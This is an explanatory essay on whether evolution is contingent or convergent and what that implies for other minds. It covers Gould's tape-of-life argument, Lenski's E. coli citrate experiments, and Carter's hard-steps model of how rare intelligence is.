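# Contingency in the evolution of intelligence, and whether other minds must resemble human ones

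## What contingency and convergence mean for minds

Human intelligence followed a long series of events, including the origin of life, the complex cell, sexual reproduction, brains, culture and language. Biologists disagree about how many of these had to happen. Some emphasise contingency, where an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently, while others emphasise convergence, where separate lineages independently evolve similar solutions. The disagreement affects what to expect of minds with a different history from human ones, whether they evolved on another planet or were built by engineers.

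The debate's standard thought experiment comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again, and asked whether the second run would look anything like the first. Gould's favourite starting point was the sea that left the fossils of the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in the Canadian Rockies more than 500 million years old. Gould thought the animals in that sea had a wider range of basic body plans than all animals alive today, and that most of the plans soon vanished. Gould suspected that survival was more like a lottery than a contest of anatomy, which the same animals would win in every replay. If ten designs out of a hundred survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors, and each leads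 to a different later history. One of the actual survivors was *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal that may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. If it had died out too, there might have been no fish, mammals or people.

Gould thought that history has causes, and that we can explain an outcome afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it at the start. For example, a lungfish may outlive better swimmers when ponds dry up because of a feature that evolved long before for some other use.

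Some of Gould's fossil evidence is now weaker, because biologists have since placed many of the strangest Burgess animals on side branches near the base of living groups. The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, accept this but deny that it helps Gould's opponents. The opponents' argument requires a contest that the best body plans would win every time, and no such contest took place if the early sea held only a few plans.

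The best-known opponent is Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who worked on the same fossils. In 1985 he wrote that a rerun of evolution might have produced wiwaxiids, scaly creatures now extinct, instead of molluscs, but he later came to hold nearly the opposite view. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that surprisingly few biological solutions work, so the same ones evolve repeatedly. By his count, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the birds. He answers the objection that theropods themselves might have been a fluke by pointing to *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile from outside the dinosaurs that looks strikingly like a theropod. His lecture *Life's Solution* adds a molecular example, the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which combines carbon dioxide with water and evolved independently at least five times.

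In the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, an article about one of his books, Simon Conway Morris extends the argument to minds. He calls intelligence convergent and expects it on any habitable planet that "doesn't boil or freeze". The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in 2012, on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that complex human intelligence is not convergent because it has evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk. Both men can cite real cases because "intelligence" covers both an octopus's playfulness and the writing of a book, but evidence that one of these can evolve repeatedly does not show that the other can.

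### Two senses of contingency

In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) distinguishes two ideas in Gould's claim. The first, unpredictability, is that identical ancestors in identical environments can still end up different, because mutations arise at random and in no fixed order. The second, causal dependence, is that different starting points lead to different results. Causal dependence is absent when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have started anywhere inside the rim, and its final position carries no trace of where. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they still carry a trace of their four-legged ancestors in the remnants of a pelvis.

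We can state the difference exactly using P(O | A), the probability of outcome O given starting state A. Chance here means that P(O | A) stays well below 1 even when A is held fixed. Sensitivity, the strong form of causal dependence, means that P(O | A) changes a great deal when A changes slightly. The marble has neither property, a lottery with the same odds from every starting state has only chance, and a chaotic but deterministic system has only sensitivity, since every probability in it is 0 or 1 but neighbouring states can lead to opposite results.

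Gould described replaying the tape of life in two ways and did not always say which he meant. In one passage the tape restarts from an identical point, and in another the experimenter alters an early event "ever so slightly". In *Replaying the Tape of Life*, on Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out that the identical replay is trivial for a determinist, because the same start and the same laws produce the same humans every time. Powell and Mariscal avoid this problem by asking about frequency. They count an outcome as radically contingent if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories, whether or not determinism is true. *Convergent minds*, an article on the evolution of cognition, likewise interprets Gould's claim as being about small changes in initial conditions.

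Beatty argues against that reading in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. A replay that begins by deleting *Pikaia* would show that *Pikaia* mattered, but not whether it survived by luck, which is what Gould wanted to know.

The two senses of contingency raise different questions about minds. No other planet starts in exactly Earth's condition, so a forecast about aliens has to rest on outcomes that would arise from different starting points, usually very different ones. Whether Earth would produce thinking beings a second time from the same starting point is a question about chance. Laboratory experiments with bacteria can test both kinds of contingency on a small scale, but they do not reproduce anything close to the evolution of a brain.

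### Convergence and parallelism

Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (marine reptiles from the age of the dinosaurs) are the textbook case of convergence, though the case is less simple than it looks. All three have a body that tapers towards both ends, fins or flippers for steering and a tail for propulsion. Dolphins descend from land mammals and ichthyosaurs from land reptiles, so neither simply inherited its shape from fish.

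Water resists every fast swimmer in the same way, and the tapered outline reduces the drag. Squid have it too, although they are molluscs with no backbone. The outline therefore looks like true convergence, because physics favours it and quite different bodies can evolve it. Sharks and dolphins also share a closer likeness that only vertebrates have evolved. Both inherited a backbone and the genetic programme that lays out a vertebrate body from their common ancestor. That part of the resemblance may be parallelism, the repeated evolution of a trait from machinery that the lineages share by descent. The biologist George McGhee has predicted that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Powell and Mariscal reply that the evidence supports predicting the outline and very little else.

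Gould's view predicts parallelism. Several groups of crustaceans turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages, each time by redeploying the same inherited pathways of development. If those pathways were an accident of history, so was everything that repeatedly evolved from them. Conway Morris therefore needs more than a long list of repetitions to prove his case, and the length of the list can mislead. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it depends on the existence of ants. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far fewer times, but they depend on the physics of water, which is the same everywhere. Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case by how specific the shared trait is, how independent the lineages were, and how common the conditions it needs are.

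Eyes are a hard case for this test. Camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs and several other groups. Yet the gene *Pax-6* triggers eye development in animals as distant as vertebrates and insects, and their common ancestor already had light-sensitive cells. Powell and Mariscal still lean towards convergence, because *Pax-6* starts the process without determining the features that make the eyes alike, and the common ancestor probably had no complex eye. They conclude that complex eyes would probably evolve again if light-sensitive cells already existed, but that it is unknown whether the cells themselves would evolve again. Claims about the repeated evolution of brains also need to state what must already have evolved.

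### Why one history is weak evidence

Everything known about the evolution of minds comes from one planet. A single trial is weak evidence about a probability, and the people studying this one are among its results. This creates an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look back only on histories that produced observers.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the effect with two hypotheses. On the first, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. On the second, it develops on one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that its own planet produced intelligence. The existence of humans on Earth is then equally probable on both, and by Bayes' rule evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged. The same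 goes for any step that intelligence requires. If it takes neurons, all observers will find neurons in their ancestry, however unlikely neurons were. (The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of such steps may still be informative.)

Traits that observers don't need are different. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% of the planets with comparable observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth is a hundred times more probable under the second hypothesis, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of echolocation being common.

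Rachell Powell, the philosopher who wrote with Mariscal, applies this reasoning to minds. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she observed that people could have asked the question even if complex minds had evolved only once. Other lineages that evolved complex minds independently would therefore provide evidence that human existence alone cannot. In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) propose that vertebrates, cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) and arthropods reached complex brains and cognition independently.

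Comparing octopuses and humans only partly escapes this bias. They last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal that already had a primitive nervous system. Any luck involved in producing that animal, or the planet it lived on, came before the two lineages split, so comparing them cannot reveal it. A milder bias also remains, because if planets differ in how readily they produce minds, most observers will live on planets that produce them readily. The intelligence that has evolved repeatedly has also so far fallen short of the human level. Shulman and Bostrom note that this gap is hard to interpret, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Powell does not claim that evolution converges all the way to human-level intelligence either, and treats cumulative culture, the keeping and improving of learned practices over generations,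 as a separate and much less likely development.

The starting premise is also disputed. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that the mere fact that one exists favours hypotheses with many observers. Anyone who accepts it should reject the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis almost without considering the biology. Shulman and Bostrom describe this argument and concede that drawing so strong an empirical conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable. Without the assumption, the argument has to rely much more on comparing separate lineages.

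### Three levels of resemblance

If the comparison favoured Conway Morris and minds of some kind turned out to be common, they could still resemble human minds more in some respects than in others. They could differ in their capacities, representations or motives. Capacities are what a system can do, such as finding its way home, making a tool or proving a theorem. Representations are the patterns of activity by which a brain or neural network encodes its inputs. Motives are what a system pursues and avoids. Whether intelligence would arise again is mainly a question about capacities, separate from whether it would represent the world as humans do or want what they want.

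The same levels apply to artificial systems. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs suit its task. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by making these predictions one after another.

Similarity in what minds can do is the easiest kind to observe and is a poor guide to the other kinds. Chess programs beat the best human players, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the programs' methods do not readily extend to other mental tasks. They suspect that octopuses and crows may likewise solve human-like problems with architectures that could never be scaled up to human thought. In conversation with Carroll, Powell gives the example of burial. Neanderthals buried their dead, and so do some social insects. The practice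 may protect both from disease, but an observer who saw only the burials could easily credit ants with beliefs about the supernatural, which they presumably lack.

Two minds can represent the world in similar ways and still want different things, as when two chess players see the same threats on the board but each wants the other to lose. Powell thinks there is good evidence that bees, much like people, perceive a unified scene with objects laid out in space, and that they grasp sameness and difference across more than one sense. A bee and a person walking through a meadow might therefore divide it up in a similar way, even though the bee is there for the nectar.

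Minds can share motives even when they have little else in common. Worms and people both seek food, but they differ greatly in how well they can find it and, as far as anyone can tell, in how they encode where it is. An ability can also be shared without the related motive, as when a language model that has no need for water describes thirst accurately and at length.

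## Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Biologists now use bacteria to rerun the tape of life on a small scale, although Gould believed that nobody could rerun the tape itself. Bacteria multiply within hours and survive freezing, so an experimenter can store the ancestors and restart their evolution from any saved point. Conway Morris, who expects evolution to repeat itself, considers such experiments the closest thing we have to a rerun.

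### Twelve populations from one clone

The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. The populations started out identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Each lives in its own flask at 37 °C with a small amount of glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. This growth takes about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100), so a year of daily transfers produces roughly 2,400 generations. The populations had passed 65,000 generations when Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed the field in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018).

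The strain does not exchange genes, and no bacteria enter from outside, so any difference between the flasks comes from new mutations and from how selection and chance act on them. Because all twelve populations started the same and live in the same environment, the experiment tests contingency as chance. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which researchers can later revive and make compete against its own descendants.

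Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, a dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, describes many changes that all twelve populations shared. They all came to outcompete the ancestor on glucose, improving rapidly at first and more slowly later. Their cells became larger and resumed growth sooner after each transfer. All twelve lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose through similar DNA deletions, and at least three genes mutated in every population.

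The details varied more among populations. When different populations had mutations in the same gene, the mutations rarely changed the same letter of DNA. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Populations that do about equally well on glucose can differ widely on other foods. In one flask, two types have lived side by side since before generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose, and the other is better at scavenging from dead cells.

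The shared changes are examples of parallel evolution, since all twelve populations inherited the same biological machinery from their ancestor. Blount cautions that such repetition does not prove evolution is deterministic, because earlier history may have left the ancestor with only a few ways it could easily evolve.

### How one population came to live on citrate

The flasks have always held a second possible food, citrate, at 1,700 micromoles per litre against 139 of glucose. Around 1950 the microbiologist Bernard Davis added citrate to a recipe for isolating mutants with penicillin, because it helped the penicillin kill bacteria. Other laboratories adopted the recipe for other purposes and never reduced the amount. Citrate does help *E. coli* absorb iron, but Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the quantity needed for that at about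 10 micromoles.

*E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell, but it cannot import citrate when oxygen is present. This inability is so stable that microbiologists use it to help identify the species. Before Lenski's experiment, the literature contained only one report of a spontaneous mutant that could import citrate in the presence of oxygen.

On 25 January 2003 a member of the laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case of cloudiness had been contamination, so the laboratory threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* growing on citrate, and DNA sequencing later found mutations that only this population carried.

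The first weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced 29 clones from the population's history and divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages. Potentiating mutations create a genetic background in which a further mutation can produce the new trait. An actualizing mutation then produces the trait, usually in a poor form, and refining mutations improve it.

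The actualizing mutation was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, including *citT*, the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. *E. coli* does not normally express *citT* when oxygen is present, but one copy ended up behind the promoter (the on-switch) of a neighbouring gene that is active in oxygen. Blount and colleagues checked this by building the same arrangement into a bacterium, from the same population, that could not use citrate. The bacterium gained the ability, but only weakly. After the glucose ran out, its cells took more than 60 hours to start growing again, although the experiment transfers cells every day. The change still gave an advantage of about 1% over unaltered cells.

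Further mutations made the cells better at growing on citrate. Early citrate users acquired extra copies of the new arrangement, nine in one clone, and cells grew strongly on citrate when researchers gave them many copies. The CitT protein exports succinate, a useful carbon compound, in exchange for the citrate it imports. A mutation that switched on another transporter gene, *dctA*, let the cells take the succinate back. By generation 33,000, citrate users were taking over the flask, and the population grew several-fold. As of 2018, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

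### Restarting from the freezer

The long wait had two plausible explanations. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population happened to accumulate. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) by reviving clones from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If the trait needed only one rare mutation, clones from every period should be equally likely to evolve it, but if earlier mutations mattered, later clones should evolve it more often.

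Later clones did succeed more often. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 × 10¹² cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, they tested 270 clones and obtained 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor's result also puts a likely upper limit on its mutation rate. If the expected number of mutants were three, a sample would contain none only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably below 3 divided by 8.4 × 10¹², or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

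By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches. In the branch that later produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 tested clones yielded citrate-using mutants in the replays, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and one within the successful branch. The outcome was contingent in the sense of causal dependence, because its chance of occurring changed with small differences in the starting genome that had arisen by luck. In 2008 Lenski told The Scientist, in *Evolution loves history*, that the findings were "perhaps the most rigorous, clear-cut demonstration" of historical contingency in evolution.

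### The challenge from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, thought the long wait had more to do with how Lenski fed the bacteria. In Lenski's flasks, cells that cannot use citrate still thrive on glucose. Van Hofwegen and colleagues set up conditions in which only cells that could use citrate could keep growing. Some cultures had citrate as their only carbon source. Others received a little glucose or glycerol, enough for about six generations, and then sat for the rest of the week before the next transfer.

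They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first weak ones took as few as 12 generations, and refined ones took fewer than 100. With Lenski's own ancestral strain, 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users in nine weeks, although five of the six had glycerol instead of glucose and none of the mutants reached the refined stage. Strains without the *citT* gene never produced citrate users. The four mutants whose genomes they sequenced had the same kind of solution as in Lenski's flask, with extra copies of *citT* and a borrowed promoter, though a different one. They concluded that the rarity of the trait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions", and that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency".

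They also explained why those conditions had delayed the trait. The daily transfer discarded 99% of the cells before a weak citrate user could benefit, and glucose suppresses *dctA*. Lenski's *E. coli*, a B strain, also has a defect that keeps *dctA* switched off, so it needs an extra mutation. K-12, the other common laboratory strain, doesn't need that mutation, so part of the delay came from the choice of strain in 1988. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* stressed this difference between the strains again when the argument resumed in 2025.

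In one sentence of the 2018 review he wrote with Blount and Losos, Lenski accepted the new mutants but pointed out that isolating them required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". Leon and colleagues, whose senior author had worked on the citrate genomes with Lenski, provided the evidence this answer needs. They inserted the actualizing mutation into the ancestor and into clones from across the population's history, then tested whether it helped each one under Lenski's usual conditions.

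In the ancestor, the mutation already increased fitness by about 1%, although this is close to the smallest effect the method can detect. It was unlikely to spread there because it had to compete with mutations that improved growth on glucose and were far more beneficial. Between about generations 10,000 and 20,000, the mutation became harmful, reducing fitness by about 5% in clones typical of the lineage and by more than 20% in a few side branches. By generation 29,000 it was beneficial again, by about 2.4%. Adaptation to glucose had slowed by then, so an advantage of that size was enough for the mutation to survive the competition. The reversal may have come from mutations that helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose.

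This changes what potentiation means in the citrate case. Early work had suggested that the background mutations made citrate use possible. Leon and colleagues argue that a weak citrate user could arise at almost any time, and that the population's evolutionary history determined whether its descendants survived long enough to improve. Under starvation, cells without the citrate mutation cannot grow, so the mutation is beneficial in any genome and its carriers do not have to outcompete glucose specialists.

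It still seems odd that the replays found no citrate-using mutants among trillions of ancestral cells when the same strain evolved the trait in six flasks. Van Hofwegen and colleagues' model may explain the difference. Under starvation, extra copies of *citT* may come first and allow a little growth, and the promoter capture can then happen among the many descendants of those cells. A trait that is very unlikely to arise in one step may arise easily in two if each step is beneficial.

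Neither experiment refutes the other. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the ancestor did not need 31,000 generations of preparation to become a citrate user, which corrects the way people often tell the story. Their claim to have disposed of contingency goes too far, because unhelpful conditions common to all the flasks can explain a long delay but not why late clones evolved citrate use more often than early ones in the replays. Whether the trait looks contingent depends on the selection regime. The relevant quantity is P(O | A, E), the probability of outcome O from starting state A in environment E. For citrate use, this probability is fairly high from many different genomes under starvation, but under daily glucose it is low and varies with the genome. A claim that a trait is contingent or inevitable is therefore incomplete without the environment.

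### Replays with ancient proteins

Lenski's frozen bacteria date back only to 1988. To restart from a much older point, biologists compare the proteins of living species, infer the sequence of the ancestral protein, and make it in the laboratory.

Starr, Picton and Thornton explored the alternative paths open to an evolving protein in *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein* (2017). The protein was an ancestor of the receptors through which steroid hormones switch genes on and off, and long ago it evolved to recognise a new DNA sequence. The researchers made a huge number of variants of the ancestor and tested which could recognise the new sequence. Hundreds did so at least as well as the version that actually evolved, by various biochemical means. All of them depended on earlier permissive mutations, which do not produce the new function themselves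 but allow later changes to work, much like potentiating mutations in bacteria. Different solutions could rely on different permissive mutations, and the starting point affected which solutions evolution would probably reach.

Here the function was far more repeatable than the sequence. An observer who knew only the historical protein might have thought that its function required that particular sequence. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reports a similar pattern in replays that began with ancestral and modern proteins. The new functions evolved readily from both when the starting proteins had the same binding abilities, but history strongly affected which sequences evolved. History also had some effect on whether the functions evolved at all.

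### From flasks to minds

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species and found that populations evolving in the same environment usually reach similar fitness, but their traits are less similar, and their genes less similar still. In one of the studies, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and grew it on maltose instead of glucose. The clones' fitness on maltose differed greatly at first but largely converged within 1,000 generations.

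Selection cannot always erase the effects of history in this way. Two closely related strains of a virus kept different capacities for further adaptation. Across the experiments, populations converged less when they had been apart for longer or had lived in more different environments. Comparisons in nature show a similar pattern. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, does it with a long finger. The reviewers conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages diverge.

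That pattern is a reason for caution about how similar other minds would be to ours. Two planets with separate origins of life would differ far more than any two flasks, so the experiments give little reason to expect alien brains to match human ones in detail. The results are more compatible with a shared capacity that many different mechanisms could provide, just as hundreds of sequences could perform the function of one protein.

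One advantage of these experiments over the history of life is that researchers can see the failures. Lenski could count eleven flasks without citrate users, whereas people can look back only on a history that produced people. But twelve runs are too few to estimate the true frequency precisely, since one success in twelve gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 38%.

The organisms are also very different from animals with brains. Citrate use needed a new switch for a transporter that the cell already had, while a brain needs many kinds of cell and a programme of development to arrange them. The review largely sets development aside, partly because so much of its evidence comes from microbes. Lenski also deliberately kept the ecology in his flasks simple, with one main food and no other species. Adding even one species can make an outcome depend on more history. In a replay with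 a virus and its bacterial host, the virus evolved a new way of infecting cells only if the host had first acquired certain mutations. Animals with brains deal with predators, prey and rivals that are also evolving, and no laboratory has replayed such conditions for long enough to see whether intelligence evolves.

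## The timing of one-time steps and how unlikely they were

We can't rerun the evolution of a brain in a laboratory, so we have to estimate its likelihood from what happened on Earth. Several innovations in human ancestry look like evolutionary singularities, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, they arose only once in the history of life. Because of the observation selection effect, we learn little from the fact that they occurred, but more from when they occurred. In the early 1980s, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared late in the period during which the Sun can keep Earth habitable, and argued that some of the steps leading to them must have been very improbable.

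### Carter's coincidence

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and a star like the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, thought the closeness of these figures needed explaining. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and stars burn slowly because gravity is weak. Neither process determines how long the other takes, so there was no reason to expect the two times to agree within a factor of about two.

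Carter compared these two times with a third, the intrinsic time. This is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely. It could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. Biologists can neither measure nor calculate it, and the possible values span many orders of magnitude. Carter therefore set aside "about the same" as an unlikely coincidence, to be considered only if evidence ruled out the other two possibilities.

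If the intrinsic time for observers to evolve were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, most observers would appear while their planet was young. Humans did not, and Carter could think of no reason why their arrival should have been greatly delayed. If the intrinsic time is much longer, most planets never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before their star fails, so every observer has an unusually quick evolutionary history. Even quicker histories are rarer still, so most observers appear after much of the available time has passed, as humans did. Carter chose the longer intrinsic time and accepted that civilisations must then be exceedingly rare, even if planets like Earth are common.

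The argument depends on how unlikely the coincidence is. The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire estimated this in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) from lists of unrelated timescales. Among about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 lie within a factor of ten of one year. Across three such comparisons, an average of 2.6% of timescales fell within a factor of ten, so Whitmire concludes that independent timescales differ by more than that about 97% of the time. But the result depends on the spread of half-lives, which range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. If biologists could show that the intrinsic time lies between 100 million and 100 billion years, with each factor of ten equally likely, it would have a one in three chance of falling between 1 and 10 billion years, and the coincidence would hardly need explaining.

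### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter modeled evolution as a series of steps, each with a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, so the average wait for a step is 1/λ. Steps with short waits, such as the evolution of eyes, are almost certain to happen and can be ignored. The hard steps remain. These are necessary steps whose average wait is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable.

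The chance that one hard step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). While t is much shorter than the average wait, this is very nearly λt. The chances of independent steps multiply, so the chance that all n have happened grows as t to the power n. Carter's 1983 model gave every step the same λ and let the steps happen in any order, which makes the chance (λt)ⁿ. Real steps often have a fixed order, since animals could not evolve before the cells that compose them. Only one of the n! possible orders then counts, and with a separate rate for each step the formula becomes:

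P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2ⁿ, which is 32 for five steps.

Suppose we look only at planets that complete all n steps within a habitable period T. The rates multiply the probability of every successful history by the same amount, so they cancel out when we compare successful histories. The dates of the steps are then distributed like n moments picked at random between 0 and T, then put in order. These moments divide the period into n + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first step and the one after the last. The gaps all have the same probability distribution, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1), and the average date of step r is rT/(n + 1).

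If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence takes five hard steps, the steps divide that time into six gaps averaging 5.5/6, or about 0.92, billion years. The steps are expected at about 0.9, 1.8, 2.8, 3.7 and 4.6 billion years, with 0.9 billion years left at the end. Earth is now about 4.5 billion years old, so humans arrived close to the expected time of the fifth step.

Planets that complete all five steps can still be very rare. If each step takes 50 billion years on average, λT is 5.5/50, or 0.11, and the chance of completing all five in order is about 0.11⁵/120, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (roughly 1 in 7.5 million). If each step took 500 billion years instead, the chance would be 100,000 times smaller, but the expected dates on the successful planets would hardly change. The dates can therefore help us estimate how many hard steps there were, but they give almost no information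 about how hard each one was.

The economist Robin Hanson explained this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the people who succeed. In one successful run, the two easy locks took about 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. Nobody could tell from these times which lock normally takes 100 hours, and a lock that normally took a million years would look much the same.

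We can estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the time already used by the time remaining. Carter put the number at one or two, since about half the Sun's life is still to come. This surprised him, because the fossil record looks like a long series of improvements and he had expected many hard steps. One possibility was that Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, which would allow more hard steps. Carter preferred another explanation, that most of the apparent milestones were unnecessary. The placenta may have been improbable, for example, but he saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have built a civilisation. If so, many details of human ancestry were contingent but did not affect whether observers of some kind would appear.

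Climate modellers later found that the brightening Sun may end complex life in about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter used this shorter window to raise the likely number of hard steps to between four and eight. His six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans, the first of which may have happened on Mars. The estimated window has since grown again. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), Graham, Halevy and Abbot argue that a longer future for life implies proportionally fewer hard steps, although even one could make intelligence extremely rare. If life has 1.9 billion years left, that would suggest two or three steps, while 1 billion would suggest four or five.

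These estimates are loose because the scatter in each gap is about as large as the gap itself. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, about 21% of successful planets would still produce observers as early as Earth did. Timing can be strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, but it cannot show whether there were three or six.

### What the dates imply about the odds

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the list of steps and used their dates to estimate the average wait for each. Most users of Carter's model instead assume that the steps were hard and ask how many there were. The paper's fullest version has four steps: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence around the present.

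"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" assumes almost nothing at the outset about how long each step takes. For each one, it gives equal probability to every factor of ten between a fast bacterial doubling time and 10 billion billion years. It then updates these probabilities on the dates when the steps occurred on Earth, correcting for the fact that observers can exist only where every step was finished in time. The update reduces the probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence from 18% to 0.03%. About 89% of the updated probability lies on combinations of rates that put the chance below 1 in 10²⁴, which is low enough that the observable universe might contain no other case.

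This large shift occurs because the dates can rule out very easy steps but not very hard ones. A step that took a billion years probably did not have an average wait of 100 million years. But a planet where intelligence evolved would show similar dates whether the average wait was a hundred billion years or a billion billion, so for waits that long, the answer depends on the range of values assumed at the start.

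Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on each step's average wait is arbitrary, and they calculate how far it would have to fall to change the conclusion. In the four-step model, it would have to fall to about 4 billion years to give a 50% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unrealistic, given how little anyone knows about the steps. If these four steps were chance events with constant rates, the result makes it hard to be confident that intelligence is common. The figure of 1 in 10²⁴ deserves much less weight, because a lower limit would have produced a less extreme number from the same fossils.

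A second independent origin would be much stronger evidence against a step being extremely rare than an earlier date would be. Even if complex cells appeared 3 billion years ago, the average wait for them could still be more than 1,000 billion years. Finding a second form of life unrelated to the first, however, would rule out an astronomically rare origin of life. Multicellular organisms evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that this transition was not astronomically rare.

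The model also implies that most observers should live near red dwarfs, if planets there are equally hospitable. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, roughly a hundred times as long as the Sun. With only two hard steps, having a hundred times as long makes success 10,000 times more likely. Because humans live near a yellow star instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less favourable to intelligent life. Climate models and astronomical observations may be able to test this.

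### Why a single origin can mislead

The candidates for hard steps come mostly from lists of things that happened once. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) considered the five most popular: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the complex cell, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. They concede that these fit Carter's model fairly well at first sight. The steps are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest interval is only two or three times the shortest. But the people who drew up the lists already knew the fossil record, and they can leave out an event that spoils the spacing.

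Mills and colleagues describe three ways an innovation could have one surviving origin without being improbable. One is that other lineages also evolved it but died out and left no trace. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that this happens often. According to *Life, the Remake*, a UC Davis article about his work, he compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before 540 million years ago, a period with much poorer evidence. Vermeij also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as the tooth on the shell that some predatory snails use. Between 50% and 75% of those groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Such small groups can easily disappear, and after a billion years nobody would know they had existed.

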